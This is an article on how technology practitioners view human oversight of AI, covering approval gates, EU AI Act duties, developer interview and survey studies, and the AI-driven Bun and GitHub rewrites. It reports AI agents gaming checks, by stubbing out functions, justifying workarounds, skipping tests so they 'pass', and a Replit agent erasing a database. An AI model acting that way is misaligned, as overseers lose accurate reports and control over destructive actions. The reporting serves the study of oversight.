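# How technology practitioners view human oversight and governance of AI

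## What human oversight and AI governance mean, and whose views are known

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people monitor an AI system and have the knowledge and authority to correct, override or stop it. AI governance is broader and covers the rules, roles and bodies that determine how people build and use AI, within one organisation or across a society. Technology practitioners are people whose job is to build, deploy, secure, audit, govern or research AI or software systems. They work with both oversight and governance, and they disagree about how much of each is enough and who should provide it.

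An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions with tools, such as editing files or sending email, to reach a goal someone has set. Suppose an online shop asks a coding agent to speed up its checkout. After an hour, the agent has traced the delay to an old table in the live database that holds customers' orders, and has written a command that would delete the table.

The shop may have set up an approval gate, where the agent must stop and wait until an engineer reads the command and allows or refuses it. Practitioners call this having a human in the loop. The shop could instead let the agent run the command while an engineer watches and can step in, which puts the human on the loop. With post hoc review, nobody watches the AI system work, and an engineer checks what it did after it has finished, for example by reading its log the next morning.

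When an engineer must approve each command before an AI agent runs it, the engineer can stop a command that would delete a database table. An engineer who monitors the agent as it works can intervene only while the command is running, and one who reviews the work the next morning can recover the table only if there is a backup. Requiring approval causes the most delay, however, because the agent sits idle until somebody answers.

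Agents have made this choice more pressing. On an Oxford Internet Institute podcast in February 2026, Johann Laux, who researches the law of oversight there, said that a doctor stays in the loop when a system only recommends a treatment, but people are on the loop at most when the system acts on its own recommendation. Maxine Setiawan, who works on responsible AI at the consultancy Accenture, said on the same podcast that having someone approve or decline is "a very old way of thinking human oversight".

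### One word at three levels

Oversight can mean one person checking one system, but practitioners also use the word for an organisation's control over all its systems, including who may connect an agent to a live database, who is told when something breaks, and who can switch the agent off. Ali Shah, who leads Accenture's responsible AI practice, described on the podcast how banks extend their existing rules for financial models to cover generative AI and agents. People also use the word for a society's control over AI development, through laws, regulators or agreements among companies on what anyone may build and how fast.

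A view at one level does not commit anyone to a view at another. For example, an engineer can insist on approving every database command and still oppose a government licence for large models. A researcher can want a treaty that slows frontier development while letting agents run unattended on a laptop overnight. If a survey asks only whether people support "human oversight", respondents may have any of the three levels in mind.

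The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework for organisations. Its *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Govern applies across the whole organisation, while the other three can apply to a particular system at a particular stage. In the shop, mapping would mean recording that the agent can reach customers' orders, measuring would mean testing how often its commands do damage, managing would mean installing the gate, and governing would mean deciding who has the authority to remove it. NIST is now revising the framework.

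Experts disagree about what counts as oversight even when one person oversees one system. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 seminar at the German computer-science centre Schloss Dagstuhl, defines oversight as monitoring and intervening "typically at runtime", that is, while the system is working. Under that definition, reviewing the logs the next morning would be a borderline case or would not count. In the same report, the lawyer Anne Lauber-Rönsberg includes more activities, such as a person examining an output after someone has contested it.

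Twenty university researchers, several of them from that seminar, have since tried to define the terms. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field has no common foundation, that oversight architectures are poorly defined and the roles in them unclear, and that practitioners struggle to design oversight or judge whether it works. Its working definition treats oversight as a deliberate activity for which an organisation must appoint particular people, train them and give them the means to intervene, so an engineer who happens to glance at a log does not qualify. The paper judges oversight successful if it makes harm less likely or less severe.

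The framework separates a task from the oversight of that task. One of its examples is a hospital where AI software looks for bleeding in head scans. The task layer holds the software, the radiologist who reads its warnings, and the clinic's protocols. The oversight layer has its own goals, staff, tools and rules, and Gaube and colleagues split it into at least three:

- Real-time oversight acts on single outputs, as when a radiologist corrects the AI-written report on one patient.
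- Systemic oversight works on many cases together. A designer follows the software's performance over time and retrains it when it drifts.
- Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. A hospital's compliance officer might use patient reports to order the retraining.

People in every layer follow the same cycle of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. If they cannot deal with a risk themselves, they escalate it to someone with more authority or expertise. The layers describe roles, so the same radiologist can be both a user of the software and its overseer.

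In the shop, the engineer at the gate does real-time oversight. A colleague who reads a month of logs and narrows the agent's permissions does systemic oversight, and a privacy officer who can bar the agent from customer records does compliance oversight. On this account, review after the fact counts as oversight as long as someone has the job and the power to act on what the logs show.

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. The exercise exposed a flaw in the hiring case, where two people formally held the overseer's role and each could leave a problem to the other. But the researchers were trying out their own template, and they did not measure whether oversight designed with it prevents more harm. Some companies already run AI agents in teams, and the researchers concede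 that real-time oversight may be infeasible where many AI systems interact. They say such systems might need guardrails built in before deployment.

### What EU law asks of overseers, and from when

The European Union's AI Act did much to popularize the term, but its idea of oversight is narrower than most of those above. Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include software that sorts job applicants' CVs, scores exams or denies people credit, and AI in robot-assisted surgery. A coding agent working on a shop's database resembles none of these, so the Act would probably leave decisions about the agent's approval gate to the shop.

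Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, a high-risk system must reach its user in a form that enables the people who oversee it, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough;
- interpret the output correctly;
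- decide not to use the system in a given case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, two competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work.

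Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to build it so that people can oversee it. Whether anyone does so depends on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* text obliges deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary, identifies a gap between the two articles, since no clause explicitly requires a deployer to keep a high-risk system under human oversight. Read literally, Article 26 settles only who oversees the system if the deployer chooses to have oversight. The commentary rejects that reading because deployers must follow the provider's instructions, which must set out oversight measures. The commentary's interpretation seems closer to what the lawmakers wanted, though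 it depends heavily on providers writing the instructions properly.

As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force six days earlier postponed them, the National Law Review reported. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products.

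One reason for the delay was that companies lacked technical standards for complying with the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard under the Act, on quality management. The standard on human oversight is still a draft. The German standards institute released the draft, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), in August and took comments until 7 October. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry lists terminology first in the draft's scope, so the official vocabulary is not yet settled.

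Laux said on the podcast that the drafters of a standard could require that the overseer receive instructions, which a company could meet by handing someone two sheets of paper explaining that errors and bias are bad. They could instead require a test of whether the overseer works with those instructions as intended. Laux would prefer the test, but admits that checking whether instructions were received is faster, cheaper and easier to scale.

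### The practitioners

Most of what is known about practitioners' views comes from five groups, whose work shows them different parts of the problem.

Software developers both use and oversee AI in their daily work. They give coding agents tasks, answer permission requests and take responsibility for the code. People who build company AI applications make tools for others, such as a customer-service assistant or a program that screens loan requests. They decide when a person must approve what the AI does, and that person is usually someone else.

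Security and audit professionals ask what a system can access and what the company can prove. In the shop, they would ask why a coding agent had permission to delete tables and whether there is a record of who approved the command. AI researchers in universities, institutes and companies study how the systems behave and where the technology is heading. Many of them are not responsible for a deployed product. Staff of frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, can see unreleased models and internal decisions that outsiders cannot. They may also have a financial stake in their employer and a duty to keep its information confidential.

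The groups overlap, so their figures cannot simply be added up. For example, a safety researcher at a frontier lab belongs to two of them and may also write software.

The radiologists, recruiters and loan officers who do much of the overseeing in high-risk settings appear in none of the five. When application builders express confidence in a human reviewer, they are often trusting a stranger to pay attention. Laux described the danger using the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone takes the impact to protect the people inside, a frontline worker placed beside an automated system can end up taking the blame, which protects the technology and its designers. Developers who review their own agents face that risk themselves, so their complaints about oversight may be better informed than other people's enthusiasm for it.

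### What interviews, surveys and open letters can show

Interviews are a good way to learn practitioners' reasons. Shah explained on the podcast that Accenture's team first works out with a client what the service should achieve, then whether AI is right for it, then how it might fail, and only then where to add people. A tick-box question would not have produced that sequence. But two consultants cannot show how many companies work this way, and their firm sells the advice. Academic interview studies are more careful, with a fixed set of questions and often anonymity, but they too tend to cover a few dozen people at most, often found through contacts, so "most interviewees" means most of that small group. Interviews also rely on people's accounts of their own conduct, and an engineer who describes a careful review may in practice approve a command after two seconds.

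An opt-in survey, which anyone who chooses to can answer, reaches far more people, but its size can mislead. For example, suppose 40 per cent of a profession's 100,000 developers distrust AI agents. If 2 per cent of the distrustful developers answer but only 1 per cent of the others do, there will be 800 distrustful replies and 600 others, and the published figure for distrust will be 57 per cent. Ten times as many replies in the same proportions would still give 57 per cent, because a larger sample reduces the margin of error but not this bias. Adjusting for age or country does little when people reply because of the opinion being measured. Such surveys are more useful for comparing answers within the sample, or for following one question over several years if the organisers recruit in the same way each time. Even then, the technology being rated may have changed. A developer who rated "AI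 tools" when they completed single lines of code was judging something very different from an agent with access to a live database.

Vendor-commissioned surveys also carry a conflict of interest, because the company paying for the survey has something to sell, often a remedy for the problem the survey finds. Bias enters more often through the choice of questions and of results to publish than through the sample, which may be decent because professional polling firms recruit many of these samples. For example, a firm that sells approval software has more reason to ask whether managers worry about unsupervised agents than to ask how often their staff click "approve" without reading. These surveys deserve more weight when the sponsor publishes the full questionnaire, explains who counted as a "decision-maker", or reports a figure that hurts its own sales.

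Signing an open letter is stronger evidence of conviction than an anonymous survey answer, because signatories stake their reputations on a particular text on a particular date, and employees who criticise their own company may risk their jobs. But open letters are poor evidence of how common a view is. Five hundred signatures cannot be converted into a percentage, because nobody knows how many people saw the letter and declined to sign. Those who stayed silent may have disagreed, feared their manager or never heard of the letter. The wording is also usually a compromise, so two people can sign the same call for "stronger oversight" when one wants an approval gate on every AI agent and the other wants a treaty.

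## Approving each AI action, or setting limits and checking results

Developers who work with AI agents disagree about where to focus their attention. Some think a person must read, understand and approve every change an agent makes. Others do most of their oversight before and after the agent works. They write careful instructions, restrict what the agent can access or change, and test the result, but may leave much of the code unread.

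In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) heard both views when they interviewed developers for Microsoft. One developer said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." This developer writes code for part of a larger system and attends meetings where colleagues' decisions depend on somebody knowing exactly how that code works. Another developer would treat the folder of code as "a complete black box", provided that people take full responsibility for the tests and the tests capture everything the product's designers want. If the requirements changed, this developer would update the tests and let the AI write the code again.

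Besides catching bugs, reading all the code helps people understand it. Someone will later have to change it, explain it to colleagues and repair it when it fails, which is hard if nobody has ever understood it. Tests don't provide that understanding, and they check only the behaviour that someone thought to test. In the online shop, they might show that the checkout is faster and every order goes through, but fail to show that the agent's new code no longer records refunds. Some damage also happens before any test can run. Dhanorkar and colleagues mention an agent from the coding company Replit that erased a database.

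One argument for limits and tests is that reviewing every action takes too much attention. One interviewee found that watching and critiquing each step was "not scalable if I have to move fast". An agent asked to fix one fault may also change other parts of the code, so a careful reviewer has to reread all of it. A computer can rerun a thousand tests after every fix, whereas a person would get tired or bored. Limits also work when nobody is watching. If the shop's agent has no permission to delete tables, it can't delete the table of customers' orders, even if the engineer approving its actions isn't paying attention.

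Much of the disagreement depends on whether anyone can specify in advance everything the software must do. If so, good tests remove most of the need to read the code, except to maintain it. Otherwise, faults can remain in unread code until a customer finds them. Few developers follow only one approach. The interviewee who approves every line also spends a lot of time configuring agents and splits work into small pieces that can be tested independently.

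### Seventeen developers and their agents

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers by video in July and August 2025, for about an hour each. They started with professional contacts and asked them to suggest others. Participants had to use agents for work at least once a week; 12 used them daily, and 13 had programmed for seven years or more. The researchers chose heavy users at well-resourced companies because they expected less experienced users to have the same problems, but worse.

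Twelve of the 17 participants worked at the researchers' own company, which sells coding agents. The researchers had not planned this, but confidentiality agreements and competition between agent makers discouraged developers elsewhere from taking part. The 12 came from separate teams, and the five outsiders described similar experiences, but the sample still depends heavily on one employer.

The interviewers asked participants what they did before, during and after an agent's work, without defining oversight for them. They sorted the answers into four forms: a priori control, co-planning, real-time monitoring and post hoc review. These categories partly reflect the order of the questions, and the researchers call them an organising device. But without being prompted, participants distinguished planning with an agent from watching it work. The Dagstuhl report's definition, which limits oversight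 to runtime, would exclude most of what these developers do.

A priori control covers what a developer sets up before giving the agent a task, such as how much it may do without being asked and which code libraries it must avoid. One participant keeps a file of standing instructions in the project folder and considers it the most important asset in the setup. Another maintains a deny list of things the agent must never delete. Some experiment in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no lasting harm. But one participant used the default settings and had hardly looked at the alternatives.

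Everyone in the study agreed that agents need constraints, but several felt they had little control over what an agent did. The researchers think one reason is that most participants steered agents through prompts, the requests they type for a particular task, and neglected standing instructions. Some also lacked basic information. One developer was unsure who had chosen the underlying model for an agent that another team had set up. Others wondered what happened to their data, including customers' data, once an agent sent it to an outside company.

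In co-planning, the agent proposes a plan before writing code, and the developer questions it until it looks right, asking, for example, why there are two components or why the folders are arranged a certain way. One participant had learned "as a hard lesson" never to leave an agent alone with a whole project. The agent had made an important technical decision in one part of the software, then forgot it hours later and made a different decision in another part. Developers now split such projects into small tasks, each confined to a few files. If an agent still misunderstands the task, one developer writes the few most important lines by hand and lets it fill in the rest.

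The hard part of co-planning is knowing how much to spell out. One developer used the example of planning a trip from X to Y with a break at T. An agent that takes the request literally writes a program with that stop fixed in it, but the developer wanted users to be able to change the length of the stop. Experienced programmers also take security, speed and ease of maintenance for granted, while an agent may ignore them unless somebody mentions them. Yet if the developer has to explain too much, they might as well write the code themselves. One participant compared writing a good prompt to composing a coherent story in about 15 seconds.

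### Why so few developers watched their agents work

In real-time monitoring, with the human on the loop, a person follows the log of the agent's actions or its running account of its reasoning. The participants rarely did this. Most never looked for the agent's reasoning, and those who did look mostly skimmed it.

Dhanorkar and colleagues hypothesize that planning made monitoring less necessary. They suggest that because developers had already split the work into small tasks, the agents finished quickly, and inspecting the finished product was easier than watching the agents work.

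The interviews suggest two further reasons. First, an agent's account of its own reasoning is an unreliable guide to what it does. One developer put the error rate at about 10 per cent and complained that the agent sounded just as confident when it was wrong. Second, watching helped little even when it revealed a problem. One participant found that agents redirected in the middle of a task did not get back on track, and so would stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again. A developer who expects to restart anyway loses little by waiting for a short task to finish.

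Developers noticed indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run, instead of watching the agent work. One had observed that an agent would start doing things nobody had asked for after 30 minutes to an hour. These habits suit a task that takes minutes and touches a few files, but are poorly suited to the shop's agent, which works for an hour and then proposes to delete a table. The researchers acknowledge that monitoring was optional for their participants because the tasks were small, and they want others to study longer and more complex work.

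### Shortcuts in review

Participants talked most about reviewing the AI's work after it was done. Reviewers typically open a diff, which shows the changed lines, and go through it file by file. Some also ask a second AI model to judge the work. How closely they look depends on what the code is for. One developer checks an agent's work more strictly than a colleague's when the agent is adding a feature to an old product with many interlocking parts. Another is happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype that only has to work in a demonstration.

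Reviewing an agent's code is harder than reviewing one's own because the reviewer didn't work out the solution. One participant wanted to make a tiny change, something like a font size, and spent quite a while figuring out the unfamiliar code. Another compared reviewing an agent's code to reading somebody else's handwriting. Agents also produce a lot of code, and reviewers have more to read after each round of corrections. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that agent makers could help by showing the purpose of each change and a proposed test beside it.

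Developers coped by relying on four shortcuts, which the researchers call heuristics. One is to treat the agent's plan as a faithful record of what it did. One participant checks the plan and the final result, and sees no need to follow the steps in between. This saves a lot of reading but works only if the agent kept to the plan. Another participant reported that agents sometimes stray from the task despite their instructions.

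Developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Test results are much quicker to read than code, and a failure shows where to look. Several participants pointed out that this check is only as reliable as the tests. This matters especially when the agent writes both the code and the tests, because an agent that misunderstands the request can build the same mistake into both. The developer who would treat code as a black box therefore insists that people review every test case.

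Some participants also skim the agent's work. One looks over the names and inputs of all the new functions before sharing any code, and asks the agent whether the odd ones are necessary. Another has the agent diagram how data moves through a large change. A reviewer can quickly spot a missing component in a diagram, but is then relying on the agent's own description of its work.

The riskiest shortcut is to trust the agent because the subject is unfamiliar. A developer who had never used a particular code library said, "I usually will have to trust the model". Another had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." A company that required human approval of every line would have recorded this as full compliance. One participant gives the same prompt to two different agents when the material is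 unfamiliar, and feels more confident if they agree. That is better than asking one agent, but two agents can make the same mistake.

Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. They attribute this to bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and knowledge settle for a good enough answer. Participants mostly had generous budgets for AI use, so their constraints were time and understanding. The two researchers who analysed the interviews at first disagreed about whether the shortcuts were risky or a way of coping. After rereading what participants had said about their motives, the researchers agreed to describe the shortcuts as imperfect but necessary.

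That judgement is fair to the developers, but it does not establish that their oversight is good enough. The researchers collected developers' descriptions of their work and did not count the faults they missed. Only experiments with planted errors can measure that. The interviews do show that reading every line is different from understanding it, which weakens the case for any rule that requires only reading.

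### What larger surveys add

The interviews took place when agents were still a minority tool. In 2025, Tech Brew (2025) reported, about 31 per cent of the 49,000 respondents to the annual survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, used agents at least once a month. In late April 2026 the site put questions about agents to 1,100 developers and other professionals, and 59 per cent used them at work. According to Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash*, the results also showed that:

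- 63 per cent rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot;
- 60 per cent block agents from making system changes that nobody has approved;
- 68 per cent prefer a single, predictable agent to a group of them.

These figures suggest that most developers want a person involved somewhere, but do not show how much that person does. Someone who never watches an agent and only skims its work at the end can truthfully say that it does not run on autopilot. Even when an agent has to wait for approval before making changes, a person can approve the request without reading it. Records of how long each request stayed on the screen would be better evidence of attention than survey answers.

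Stack Overflow also does not specify whether the percentages include the 41 per cent who use no agents, attributing them only to "technologists" and "survey respondents". If they do, some of the people counted as never letting an agent run alone do not use agents, and actual users are less cautious than the figures suggest.

Worries about agents eased as use grew. The share of respondents who strongly agreed that accuracy was a barrier fell from 57 per cent in the 2025 survey to 47 per cent in April 2026, and the share who strongly agreed that security was a barrier fell from 56 to 44 per cent. The comparison is rough because the 2025 survey was far larger and may have reached different people.

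The site's next annual survey, which Stack Overflow (2026) published in October, drew 30,903 responses. It asked how far people trust the output of AI tools or agents in their work:

| Answer | Share of the 14,304 who replied |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
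| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Nearly half said their trust depends on checking, and hardly anyone trusts AI with important decisions. Stack Overflow nevertheless describes the result as a large rise in trust, from 31 per cent in 2025 to more than 87 per cent. It reaches 87 per cent only by counting everyone with any trust at all, including people who would use AI only for low-risk tasks. The share with a favourable view of AI tools rose much less, from 60 per cent in 2025 to 62 per cent in 2026. Most of the apparent rise in trust probably comes from how Stack Overflow worded and grouped the answers.

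Stack Overflow's annual surveys are opt-in, and Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see them. In 2026 Stack Overflow also reworded its question about AI use and stopped asking whether respondents were developers by profession, which makes comparisons between years less reliable than comparisons within one year. In *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), Stack Overflow reports that 67 per cent of people who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know well, 61 per cent use it for debugging, and only 20 per cent use it to deploy, run or repair live systems. Developers seem to give AI the most freedom where they can recognise and undo a mistake, and the least where a mistake would reach customers.

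This fits the answer that trust depends on easy verification, but it seems to conflict with the interviews, in which developers trusted agents because they could not check the agents' work. Both can be true if people prefer to use AI for work they know well but rely on trust when a deadline pushes them into unfamiliar work.

### Rewriting Bun in eleven days

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, the engineer who created Bun, took limits and tests much further than anyone in the Microsoft study. Bun runs software written in JavaScript and TypeScript, two of the main languages of the web, and has about 22 million downloads a month. Sumner wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust because Bun had repeated memory errors, such as using memory after releasing it. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a working program, catches many of these errors before the program can run.

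The old code had 535,496 lines. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew it well would need about a year to translate it by hand. With up to 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude running at once, the job took from 3 to 14 May and would have cost about $165,000 at customer prices. These details come from Sumner's own account on Bun's blog, published in July. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a version of Claude that the company had not yet released. His account is therefore also an advertisement, though an unusually frank one that includes the false starts and bugs.

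Sumner's preparation closely resembled a priori control and co-planning. He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express each common pattern of the Zig code in Rust, and the discussion became a written guide. Claude then went through every data structure and documented how long each piece of memory had to last. Sumner read both documents and tried the method on three files before running the agents on all 1,448.

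For each piece of work, one copy of Claude wrote the code and at least two others did the review that humans usually do, looking for reasons the code would fail. The reviewing copies started with a fresh context, so they had not seen the first copy's reasoning. Sumner compares this with the normal practice among human programmers of having code reviewed by someone less eager to see it accepted. Another copy then made the corrections.

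Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading what these loops produced. Two minutes into the full run, agents began setting aside and discarding one another's unfinished work, so Sumner had the instructions changed to forbid the commands that did this. Later, while trying to make the code compile, agents replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to explain, and the problem stopped within a few hours. When something went wrong, Sumner preferred to correct the process that produced the code and let the agents redo the work.

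This is much more monitoring than the 17 developers reported, which supports the idea that they skipped it because their tasks were short. But Sumner monitored differently, looking for patterns of bad behaviour across many agents rather than trying to follow each one. For part of the project, the agents fixed errors overnight while the team slept. In Gaube and colleagues' terms, this was closer to systemic oversight than to real-time oversight of single outputs.

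The main check on the result was Bun's existing collection of tests, which performs more than a million individual checks. Because its authors had written the tests in TypeScript, they could run them on the Rust version without translating them. At first 972 test files failed; two days later 23 did. Before accepting the new code into the project, Sumner:

- waited until every test passed on Linux, macOS and Windows;
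- confirmed that the tests were really running, since an agent can make a test "pass" by skipping it;
- tried out a number of commands by hand;
- checked that the reviewing agents were catching differences between the old and new code;
- read a lot of the Rust code side by side with the Zig original.

After accepting the code, the team put it through 11 rounds of AI security review and set up fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of strange inputs to see what breaks. Claude proposes fixes for whatever the fuzzing finds, and people review them. In June, Anthropic began shipping the Rust version inside Claude Code, its coding agent. The programmer Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in a copy of Claude Code, which confirmed that the new Bun was running on users' machines. The team released it to everyone on 20 August, when Sumner and four colleagues announced the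 stable version in *Bun 1.4* (2026).

### What the tests missed

By July, users and developers had found 19 faults that the rewrite had introduced, and the team had fixed them all. That is a small number for a program of this size, and Sumner also counted 128 old bugs that the new version fixed. But a million checks and at least two AI reviewers had missed all 19 faults. Passing tests are good evidence that code works, but the Microsoft interviewees who treated them as a guarantee were too confident.

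Two of the faults differ in whether a person reading every line would have done better. In one, a line of code both checked a condition and updated a list. The Zig and Rust versions looked almost identical, but Rust removes that kind of check from the version that goes to users, and the update was removed with it. Everything worked in the developers' test builds. A human reader could easily have missed this too, because the line looks right and spotting the fault requires knowing a subtle difference between the languages.

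The other fault was easier to see. An agent had entered 64 as a temporary value where the original used 2,048, and had left a comment saying it was a placeholder. As a result, Bun could handle about 270,000 file names instead of 8.4 million, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. Anyone who read the comment carefully would have known the work was unfinished.

Critics of the rewrite objected mainly to the unread code. Two days after Sumner accepted the rewrite, the developer Liu (2026) wrote that Claude had both written and reviewed the code, and that no human had read all of it. Liu argued that tests confirm known behaviour along known paths, but may miss how the program behaves under heavy load or when recovering from an error. Sumner's later account of reading "a lot" of the code does not contradict the claim that no one had read all of it. The copies of Claude that reviewed the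 code were also only partly independent of the one that wrote it. They started with a fresh context and had not seen its reasoning, but they had the same training and could share its weaknesses.

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), Zig creator Andrew Kelley complains mainly about the quality of Bun's code, which the Zig team had followed with growing alarm for years. A Chinese news report, 机器之心's *仅11天，Claude重写百万行代码，AI史诗级工程却引来愤怒* (2026), relays the question that matters most for oversight, which is why the tests, if they are so thorough, did not catch the bugs in the Zig version.

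Kelley is right that the tests had missed many memory errors. But Sumner was relying on the tests only to show that the new program did what the old one did. Rust's compiler was supposed to catch the memory errors. It can't catch all of them, because about 4 per cent of the new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer is responsible for some of the compiler's checks. It would be sensible for reviewers with limited time to read those blocks first.

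Others thought the rewrite had followed enough procedure to answer the critics. AkitaOnRails, a developer who declares a bias in favour of the rewrite, praises Sumner in *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) for describing trial runs, hostile reviewers and corrections to the process, and for not pretending that a single prompt had done the job. Sumner answered the demand for understanding by saying that the team could maintain lines it had never read because it already knew the design. The agents had translated the program almost mechanically and kept its structure, so anyone who understood the Zig code could follow the Rust code.

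### GitHub's slower route

In 2026, GitHub rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent, going from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Stephen Toub wrote that September, in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026), that a rewrite of this size had not been affordable before agents. Headlines credited one engineer and $120,000 of AI use, an account that Jovanović treats as partly hype in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026).

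GitHub replaced its code piece by piece, whereas Sumner replaced everything at once. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the migration took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, which are proposed changes that wait for someone to accept them. The engineers used an interface that lets old and new code work together in the same program, so they could keep releasing the product throughout. They combined automated tests with human review.

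The gradual method is clearly better for oversight. People had 128 chances to reject a change, and if a release went wrong, they had fewer recent changes to search. Sumner had considered and rejected this method because an incremental rewrite requires temporary code to connect the old and new parts, which in Sumner's experience makes the work more painful. GitHub accepted that drawback and took about nine times as long. Even so, if the new code were spread evenly among its pull requests, each would have had more than 6,000 lines, and human reviewers are unlikely to have understood every line.

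### When an engineer can leave code unread

Both projects were well suited to limits and tests because they were translations. The old program already showed what the new one should do, so engineers could run both and compare them. This comes close to meeting the condition set by the Microsoft interviewee who would treat code as a black box if the tests captured everything the designers want. An engineer building a new refund system for the shop has no old version to compare it with. They would have to decide what counts as correct before testing it, and could easily leave something out.

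In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, published in the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, Gergely Orosz names three things that anyone copying Sumner would need: a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite, and a willingness to spend heavily without knowing how well it will work. The need for an expert is easy to overlook. Sumner's years building the program allowed him to tell that an empty stand-in was a cheat and that a long comment probably hid a bad workaround. A newcomer running the same 64 agents might have seen only that the errors were disappearing.

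Bun's development has since moved beyond translation. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, published in August 2026, shortly before the stable release, Piirainen, a worried user, counted more than 5,000 open pull requests. Over the previous month, an automated account had made about 15,800 changes to the code, and Sumner had made 790. Sumner said that six months earlier most of the project's pull requests had come from people prompting Claude, whereas now most came "from Claude prompting Claude". The long queue does not show that the accepted changes are bad, and the team still has its tests. But the team can no longer use the old Zig program to check new features and fixes, and somebody has to decide which of the thousands of open pull requests a person should read.

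## Oversight as authority and responsibility inside an organisation

When practitioners who run AI systems inside organisations talk about oversight, they often mean who has the authority to decide what a system does, override it or stop it. For example, whoever decides which of Bun's thousands of open changes a person should read has more influence over the software than any one reader.

An approval gate settles only part of this. In the online shop, somebody other than the engineer at the gate gave the agent access to the live database, chose its model and decided which commands need approval. After an accident, somebody must decide whether the agent may run again. When the shop retires the agent, somebody must cancel its passwords and decide how long to keep its logs. The engineer may have no say in any of these decisions.

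*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) maps such decisions with a responsibility assignment matrix, a grid with the groups of people involved along one side and the stages of a system's life along the other. Each cell records how much responsibility a group had at that stage. If the shop drew up a grid and found nobody responsible for "retirement", it would know that the agent might keep its passwords long after people had stopped using it.

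Naming someone as responsible for oversight achieves little if that person can only give advice. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) calls on organisations to name the person who can stop a system, not just recommend a stop or request a delay. It compares this to a rocket launch, where each station answers in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. If a system goes live despite a serious warning and causes harm, the organisation should also be able to name the person or body that owned the decision.

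### How support staff gained control of a chatbot's knowledge

*Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development* (Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij and colleagues, 2026) follows a customer-support chatbot from the first requirements to launch preparations. A software company wanted to answer customers faster and guide them more accurately through troubleshooting. Two engineers who built the chatbot each wrote a diary of the project, drawing on evaluation logs, deployment records and lists of questions the system had failed to answer. They wrote the diaries retrospectively, so hindsight may have affected the entries, but each engineer checked the other's entries and a third researcher verified them.

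In the first prototype, a language model wrote answers from passages retrieved from the company's bilingual manuals. The answers often differed from what support staff did. For example, the manual's fix might be to reinstall a program, when staff know that signing out and back in usually works. Having a support worker approve or correct each answer before it went out would have been a poor remedy, because the manual would not have changed and the same mistake would have come back the next day.

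The team instead rebuilt the chatbot around procedures written by people. The new version identifies the topic of a question, asks for clarification if necessary, collects the details it needs and retrieves the matching troubleshooting steps. Language models still help to classify questions and pick out details. Through a web page, support staff can:

- update the topics the chatbot covers;
- specify which details it must collect from the customer;
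- log questions it could not resolve;
- see where its knowledge has gaps.

Others kept authority over the rest of the project. Management set the strategic priorities, software engineers dealt with the constraints on deployment, and a central AI engineer turned everyone's needs into specifications. Support staff could use their web page to change what the chatbot told customers, but not to choose which model it used or when it launched. The study doesn't identify anyone who could switch the chatbot off, and it gives no figures on whether the answers improved, although the team tracked accuracy throughout. The study illustrates well how to give authority to the people who know the work, but it is much weaker evidence that doing so produces a better chatbot.

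The researchers also interviewed eight AI experts from universities and industry, whom they found through their own networks and who each had at least three years' experience. They broke the diaries and interviews into about 2,300 short labels and merged these over five rounds into four themes:

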